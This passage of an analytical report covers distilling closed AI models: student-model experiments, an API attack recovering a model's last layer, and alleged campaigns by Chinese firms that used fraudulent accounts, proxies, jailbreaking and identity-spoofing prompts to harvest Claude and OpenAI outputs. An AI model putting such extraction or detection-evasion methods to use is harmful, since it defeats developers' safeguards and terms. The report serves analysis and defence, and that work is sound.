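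Length alone did not explain the results, because students trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's longest successful trajectories did slightly worse than those trained on its shortest. When the researchers excluded steps in which DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected something relevant to a later action, the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%, compared with 19.7% when they excluded the same number of other steps. That student even did better when trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek-V3.2 trajectories than on 8,100 successful ones from Claude, though the smaller student did badly when trained on the failed trajectories.

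Some of the flaws that make a model's outputs poor training data are easy to fix, which limits the protection they give to developers of the best closed models. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes coding agents that got worse after training on successful trajectories from OpenAI's o3-mini. Because o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its action in the next, the agents learned to produce reasoning without ever acting. Joining each pair of turns into one fixed the problem. A competent imitator can also ask the closed model to work differently, for instance by inspecting every file before changing it.

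Long tasks are harder to imitate because the student has more chances to depart from the teacher's way of working. If the chance is 2% at each step, there is a 64% chance that it will do so within 50 steps, and it may then face a situation that its examples don't cover. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends keeping some trajectories in which the teacher makes a mistake and corrects it, since collecting only clean successes can remove what a student needs to learn to recover. The survey also describes a shift towards getting the teacher's help with situations that students reach. An imitator that does this must send more requests to the closed model, which gives the model's developer more chances to notice.

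Agents' skills can carry over to unfamiliar software. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) trained a student model to reproduce scientific computing work and tested it on 20 families of programs for which the teacher had produced no successful examples. In physics and engineering simulation, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The whole test had only 46 tasks, so this increase represents only a few more successes.

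### More data and stronger teachers

More examples help up to a point. Yang and colleagues raised their larger student's score to 24.3% by increasing the training set to 15,300 trajectories. Variety also helps, though the effect was small in *Self-Supervised Scaling*. Going from 250 to 838 different trajectories, with the total amount of training text held constant, raised the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 48.3% to 50.6%. Very small students soon reach a limit. In *AgentArk* (2026), the results of a 0.6-billion-parameter model levelled off or got worse as it trained on more examples.

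Researchers disagree about how good the teacher should be. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, who predicted a student's error from its size, the amount of training text and the teacher's error. For a student of fixed size with a fixed amount of text, better teachers helped up to a point, beyond which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse. More training moved that point. These experiments concerned the first stage of a model's training, so the exact relationship may not hold for imitators.

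*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found something similar with reasoning traces. Teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced weaker students than a teacher with 32 billion. A very weak student gained little from R1, a strong student could gain little from a small teacher, and no simple rule based on size or model family predicted the best match. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), examples from a larger teacher raised a student's score by 6.5 points on the chemistry task it had trained for, but lowered its scores on related and unrelated material by four to five points.

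On the other side, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) argues that stronger teachers usually still produce better students in practice, partly because they solve more problems and so provide more usable examples. It advises first checking that distillation helps the student at all, then choosing the better teacher if the difference between candidates is large. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared two teachers of equal size, one of them a reasoning model, which scored 88.6 and 68.8 for the quality of their summaries. Their students, each with under a billion parameters, scored 75.1 and 56.9, a gap nearly as large as the one between the teachers. The weaker teacher's student did no better than an untrained one.

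These findings are compatible. A stronger teacher model offers more to learn, but its examples help only if the student model can learn from them. An imitator with plenty of money can improve the match by using a larger student or trying several teachers. Someone with a small model and little time may well do better with a weaker teacher.

One way to compare the experiments is to divide the student's improvement by the teacher's initial lead, which gives the share of the original gap that training closed.

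| Experiment | Skill | Student before and after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gudibande and colleagues, broad data | Facts | 20 → 15 | 31 | −45% |
| Gudibande and colleagues, narrow data | Facts | 20 → 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Competition maths | 26.7 → 50.0 | 60.0 | 70% |
| *TAD* | Placing objects | 26.2 → 76.6 | 93.8 | 75% |
| *Different Teachers*, reasoning teacher | Summaries | 56.4 → 75.1 | 88.6 | 58% |
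| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Command-line tasks | about 3.5 → 20.6 | 39.3 | 48% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Command-line tasks | about 3.5 → 15.5 | 69.4 | 18% |

The value of 0.6 for r in the earlier example is therefore plausible for a narrow skill with good training examples, but looks high for long computer tasks. These shares could be misleading estimates of r for two reasons. First, academic researchers mostly use small students and thousands of examples, while a large company could use a much bigger student and millions of examples. Second, r covers everything an imitator can do, including what its base model could do before training on the teacher's answers, so r can be high even where distillation added little.

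### Imitation within a full training programme

Fine-tuning on another model's answers is at most one of the many stages of training a competitive model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that closed models' answers matter mainly near the start. A developer entering a new field, such as research-level physics, can collect questions, get a leading model's reasoning on them, and use about a million examples in all to train its own model in the basics of the subject. The developer then does a great deal of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

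Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He doubts that anyone uses the most expensive closed models as graders at scale, because the cost would be too high and the grades too unreliable. He also reports that teams building open training datasets have struggled to get better results from the strongest teachers, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. His argument is based on experience, with no experiment that removes the closed model's answers from a leading open model's training and measures the loss. Such an experiment would be the best evidence on how much imitation adds, but would cost as much as training the model again.

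Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that many leading developers now distill mostly from their own models. They train separate copies of one base model to specialise in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combine the specialists' skills in a single student. The student generates its own answers and the specialists grade every token. This requires access to the specialists' token probabilities, so a developer can do it with its own models or open-weight ones, but not with a competitor's closed model.

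### Recovering weights through an API

A few researchers have tried to work out a closed model's weights from its responses instead of training an imitator. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

The last layer is a large table of numbers that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible token. The internal state is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 7B, 4,096 internal numbers determine 32,000 scores. In a tiny model with two internal numbers and five tokens, every list of five scores would be a combination of the same two basic lists, whatever the prompt. Counting the basic lists reveals the size of the internal state, and the lists themselves reveal the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

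The method needs much more precise information about the scores than ordinary text contains. Some APIs provided it indirectly by letting customers see the probabilities of likely tokens and adjust the scores. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission for their tests and warned the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers confirmed the size of the internal state and estimated that extracting the last layer would cost under $2,000, but they did not extract it.

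The last layer is a small part of a model. It would be about 2% of LLaMA 7B, or 131 million numbers, and about 0.4% of LLaMA 65B. The method works because that layer only multiplies and adds. The earlier layers also apply nonlinear operations, and Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for extending the method to them. Without those layers, the recovered layer cannot turn a prompt into an answer.

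## Distillation campaigns observed in use

Since January 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of training imitator models on closed models' answers, and in 2026 the US government joined them. There is fairly good evidence that people at several Chinese companies collected millions of answers through false accounts, although most of it comes from the companies that complained. It is much less clear how much those answers improved the Chinese models, and the value of a recall depends on this.

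### OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a few weeks after V3, the general model R1 is based on. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, very little by American standards. OpenAI and Microsoft soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. The two companies investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Neither the companies nor Sacks published that evidence.

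The dispute was mainly about the reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, which customers could not see in full. Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting them by jailbreaking, or wording requests to get around a model's restrictions. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning when its R1 report appeared in Nature in September 2025. It said that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which happened to contain answers from OpenAI's models. That could explain some resemblance between the models, since the web held a lot of ChatGPT's writing by 2024, but outsiders cannot easily check DeepSeek's account.

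OpenAI gave more detail in a 12 February 2026 memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China. It said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers automatically for distillation, according to the passages quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and said most of the distillation it saw came from China, with a little from Russia. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters.

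Some of this is weak evidence of distillation. Customers normally use an API by writing code, and anyone in China has to hide their location to use OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not serve the country. The memo therefore makes a good case that DeepSeek's staff broke OpenAI's terms, but to show distillation, OpenAI would also need to know what DeepSeek did with the answers, which it could only infer. OpenAI worded its claim carefully, saying it had evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026).

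In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that two other American developers, Google and xAI, had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) eleven days after OpenAI's memo. In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

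In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, allegedly held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

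| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Accounts | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, use of tools and computers, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Coding, use of tools |
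| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, long tasks carried out by agents |

DeepSeek is the best known of the four but accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its requests were unusual. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. This produces something like a reasoning trace even when the developer hides the real one. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and those grades could be used to train a student model by reinforcement learning. A third group asked Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thinks these were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

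Moonshot first collected a wide range of Claude's answers and later tried to reconstruct its reasoning traces. The Alibaba operators focused on Claude's most valuable skills, software engineering and working as an agent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

Such campaigns are hard to spot partly because their requests are spread over many accounts. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 requests a day over 45 days, but with 25,000 accounts, that was only about 26 per account per day, fewer than many programmers send. The true rate per active account was probably higher, since some accounts would have replaced others that Anthropic had banned. Even so, a limit low enough to stop such an account would also annoy many paying customers.

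### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic says it tied each of the February campaigns to a company "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses, which show what network a request comes from, and looked for signs that accounts shared servers or other infrastructure. It also examined metadata, such as the time of each request and the account details. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their own services.

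The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, dividing work among many accounts so that it runs faster and no single account attracts attention. Anthropic then used metadata to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans.

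The clues differ in strength. Unrelated customers of one reseller may share an address and a payment method, so those clues could wrongly link them. A match with a named employee is much harder to explain innocently, though the employee might have acted without the company's approval. Lambert suspects that a few people ran DeepSeek's small campaign without most of their colleagues knowing.

Anthropic also had to work out what the requests were for. It gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any analyst might write that once, but when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, they are most likely collecting training data.

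US agencies later said that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have come from engineers at work rather than from an effort to collect training data. Their use would still have broken Anthropic's terms, but it would have taught MiniMax's models little or nothing unless somebody saved the results for training. The totals could therefore be too high, but they could also be too low, because Anthropic could count only the exchanges it found.

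No outsider has checked the counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, labels them allegations by the provider. Anthropic competes with the accused companies, and it used the findings in its February post to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It says it has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, who are therefore better placed than the public to judge the counts.

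### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so many Chinese developers use transfer stations. The operator of a transfer station obtains a large number of accounts with American AI companies and resells access to them. The station forwards each customer's request under one of its own accounts and sends back the answer. The American company sees the station's account and address, but not who the customer is.

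Anthropic found that one of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some of them through outside cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. The operators also mixed requests for training data with requests from unrelated customers, which made the traffic look more ordinary.

Low prices also attract customers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that transfer stations charge a fraction of the official rates. Flat monthly subscriptions are one source of savings. AI companies set the fee assuming that most subscribers will use far less than their limit, so a group that shares a subscription and uses all of it gets much more computing than it pays for. US agencies accuse StepFun, another Chinese developer, of running pools of employees' accounts in this way.

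Some developers have also built software that chooses among several routes to a model, removes identifying details from requests and switches routes automatically when one stops working, so losing an account barely affects them.

Many people in China who use transfer stations presumably just want help with their code or their English, so using one isn't proof of distillation. Mixing ordinary users with distillers makes attribution harder, because an investigator who has identified a station still has to work out which requests came from which customer. A station's operator could also copy everything that passes through and sell it as training data, a risk that Anthropic's figures do not cover. A developer that never contacted Claude might then obtain its answers to ordinary users.

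### MiniMax's switch to a new model

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

According to SecureWorld, the US agencies treated the speed of this switch as a sign that MiniMax was watching for new releases and had its systems ready. That seems likely, but the switch may also have been easy. Each API request contains the name of the model that should answer it, and software that sends thousands of requests can change that name in all of them at once. Legitimate customers also move quickly to new models.

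The speed matters more for recall. If a campaign as large as the one attributed to Alibaba moved half its requests to a new model one day after release, it would collect about 320,000 answers a day. If the developer discovered a danger and withdrew the model at the end of the third day, as happened with Fable 5, the campaign would already have about 640,000 answers. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a student model's mathematics with only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. So even if a developer withdraws a model within days of release, somebody may already have collected enough of its answers to teach another model a narrow skill.

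Early discovery let Anthropic ban accounts and study the methods while they were in use. But the count still reached 13 million, and Anthropic could not delete answers that MiniMax had already saved.

### The White House memo and the joint advisory

The US government made the same accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He said the groups used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. The memo named no companies. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copies lack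 the full capabilities of the originals, which is consistent with the experiments on imitators.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six developers in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and accused them of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

| Company | Period alleged | American models allegedly used | What they allegedly improved |
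|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 listed, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, several Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
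| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent skills of Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Among other details, the agencies reported that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into answering as if it were a MiniMax product. An imitator would have a practical reason to do this. Lambert explains that models trained on Claude's answers pick up its habits of speech, including calling themselves Claude, and some Chinese models have introduced themselves that way. Anyone can observe such slips without access to a company's records, but they are weak evidence of distillation, because a model can also learn to call itself Claude from conversations posted online.

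The agencies went further than the companies had. They called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, their position is that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice without directing it.

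The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its V3 report that the figure covered only the final training run. Paying for access would probably not have added much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost between $22,500 and about $56,000, assuming an illustrative 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens. The agencies' objection makes more sense if "true cost" means what American companies spent developing models that could give such answers.

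The agencies' account does not count as fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Its descriptions of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and DeepSeek's requests for written-out reasoning closely match what Anthropic had published in February, and the agencies cited industry disclosures about the size of proxy networks. Other parts go beyond Anthropic's public claims. For example, Anthropic dated the Alibaba campaign to spring 2026, while the agencies described distillation by Alibaba in late 2025. An intelligence agency may well have sources it will not reveal, but outsiders then have to take its word.

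### Source models that came out too late

Part of the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At most three of the 12 were on sale when DeepSeek released R1: GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. Several of the others came out many months later.

DeepSeek released new versions of V3 in March, August, September and December 2025, and a new version of R1 on 28 May. These later versions explain some of the entries on the list.

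| American model on the list | Released | DeepSeek models that it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | The May version of R1, and possibly the March version of V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Versions of V3 from August onwards |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Versions of V3 from August onwards |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Versions of V3 from September onwards, and just possibly August's |
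| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Versions of V3 from September onwards, and just possibly August's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | The December version of V3 |

The claim about V3 can be true if "V3" covers the whole series. In that case, DeepSeek must have kept collecting answers at least into the autumn, and the agencies' end date of mid-2025 would be wrong. No version of R1 could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek last updated R1 before either came out.

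The allegations also contain smaller oddities. Moonshot's list has both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for one Google model. It also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without false accounts. MiniMax allegedly used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but Google didn't release Gemini 3 Pro until November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. A later version of M2 could again explain this.

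The most likely reason for these errors is that somebody listed every American model a company was seen using and attached the whole list to that company's best-known products. The evidence of use could still be true, but the advisory is a poor guide to which American model helped train which Chinese one, which is what the most politically important claim is about.

### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

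Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and using the results in K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made the alleged distillation possible. In September the agencies repeated the claim, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

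Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new leading model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). His dates leave out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before its suspension, so Moonshot could have had access to it for about two and a half weeks.

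That is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but fine-tuning is quicker. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If all of K3's parameters were used, fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10²² operations. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would finish in about 12 hours, or in about five days for 10 billion tokens. Moonshot could therefore have added Fable 5's answers near the end of training, and Xian's reply does not rule this out.

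Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because of the timing. He says that fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is normally followed by long training, and a late addition would leave little time for that. K3 may well have benefited from older Claude models, whose answers Moonshot had allegedly been collecting since 2025, but the public evidence does not support a large contribution from Fable 5.

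Anthropic is probably best placed to settle the matter because it kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. If Moonshot did collect useful answers between 9 and 12 June, the order that took Fable 5 off the market could not have removed them. If Moonshot then trained K3 on those answers, it could not withdraw them either after publishing the model's weights.

### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry responded to the accusation against Moonshot in late July. In the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said that the American claims lacked any actual evidence and ignored how little time separated the Chinese and American releases. CSET remarks that the ministry rejected the charge of distillation while also arguing that companies in both countries distill all the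 time. Both positions can hold if Chinese companies distill in general but did not in the disputed cases, though it remains unclear which facts the ministry denies.

CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. This may be true, but it is often a different act because it needs no false accounts. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation.

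After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Writing in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complain in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies provided no evidence. That complaint is fair about the lists linking particular models, but it goes too far because the advisory describes methods and behaviour in some detail. Fudan University in Shanghai had similarly interpreted the White House memo as part of a new round of technology controls driven by unease over Chinese open models.

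People outside China were sceptical too. Shen quotes AI experts who called the charges against Moonshot "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that in February many commentators found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement has no bearing on whether Anthropic's counts are right.

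### Chinese papers, patents and job advertisements

Reuters found evidence that does not depend on American companies' records. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. In them, researchers openly describe how they trained Chinese models on American ones. Reuters published the results in November 2026, and AsiaOne carried the report as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

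In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model how to divide programming work among several agents.

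A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. According to Reuters, the practice has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the examples.

The documents establish intent, which server logs cannot do, because in them the researchers say what they did with the answers. They also make it less likely that the operation was wholly secret, since a company that publishes its method in a paper evidently does not regard it as shameful. Distillation as such is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but do not tell companies to distill American models.

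However, most of the examples are small and involve older teachers, so they are weak evidence about the leading Chinese models. One method adds a few thousand translated answers to Qwen2.5, which is far smaller than a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

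An earlier Reuters review, published in July and based partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, covered more than 80 papers and patents from institutions with military or security links. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises the finding that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army were using American models' outputs to train small, specialised models that run on their own computers. If those models work, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can switch them off, and the institutions could keep them secret. A private escape can therefore happen through distillation as well as through theft of weights.

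### The size of the collections and their effect

The table compares the campaigns with other training datasets, since the numbers of exchanges mean little on their own. In February, Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table uses the same assumption for DeepSeek and Alibaba. The figures for public fine-tuning sets come from RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. The last row gives the amount of text that DeepSeek used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text of all kinds.

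| Data | Exchanges or prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | About 10 million |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 500 million |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | About 10 billion |
| Claude exchanges attributed to DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Claude exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax | 16.4 million | 150 to 400 billion |
| Claude exchanges attributed to Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
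| Pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 | | 14.8 trillion |

On these figures, even the Alibaba collection is at most about 5% of the size of a pretraining set, but it is at least 29 times the size of OpenThoughts 3, a large public collection of reasoning examples. That is too little text to give a model general knowledge, but enough to teach it particular skills.

The upper figures are probably too high, because an agent usually sends the whole history of its task with each new request, so the same text is counted repeatedly. If a task takes 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens, the first contains 1,000 tokens and the last 20,000. The average is 10,500, within Lambert's range, but the task contains only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. At 1,000 new tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have about 16 billion tokens of distinct text and Alibaba about 29 billion. Both amounts are still larger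 than OpenThoughts 3 and similar to the 20 billion tokens that Lambert's own team used to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3.

Developers also discard much of what they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept fewer than 2% of their examples. The volume collected is therefore evidence that a company had enough material to matter, but it doesn't measure how much the company gained. Lambert thought DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, but that the other two collections could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' skills, and he doubted that anyone could express its effect as a number of months.

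An American official who knew about talks with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, and neither has published a test that would separate the causes. The experiments on imitator models fit the second view somewhat better for broad ability. But distillation could still have had a large effect on the coding and agent skills that the campaigns targeted, especially where a developer had little to build on.

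ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a rough comparison case because it reportedly banned distillation. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, says that founder Zhang Yiming forbade researchers to distill rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have accused ByteDance, and several smaller companies that they did accuse have overtaken its models. That would be expected if distillation helps a great deal. But ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that its researchers obeyed the ban.

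It may also have needed distillation less. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distill because they lack good data, while those inside big technology companies can draw on their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba counts against a simple version of this theory, because Alibaba allegedly ran the biggest campaign despite owning one of the world's largest online shopping businesses. Its shopping records are presumably of little help in teaching a model to write software.

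## How fast open-weight models catch up

The value of a recall also depends on how soon an open-weight model gains the same skill. Estimates range from about three to ten months. The shortest estimates come mostly from well-known tests, and the longest from tests whose questions developers have never seen.

### How a lag is computed

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models rarely take all the same tests, so a simple average would favour those that took easy ones. The index instead estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark at the same time, using this relationship:

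expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 would be expected to score 50%, and one with an ECI of 158 about 69%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The lag is the time since that date.

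| Model | Access | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 11 December 2025 | 153.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open weights | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 led until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind when Moonshot released it. Counting from GPT-5's release instead would give 256 days, or more than eight months. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears. Counted from 18 November, it would have reached 191 days by 28 May if none had appeared by then.

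Epoch's main estimate uses a more lenient comparison because the scores are uncertain; the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as caught up if it ranks ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. If Kimi K2.6 passed this test against December's leading models but failed it against Claude Opus 4.6, its lag on release day would fall from 153 days to 74. Under this rule, noisier measurements produce shorter lags.

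From January to late May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months under the lenient rule and six under the strict one. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so the headline figure of four months is probably too low.

Epoch gives two other reasons to think so. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder for public benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The second reason matters less for recalls, which concern only released models.

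### Estimates from other tests

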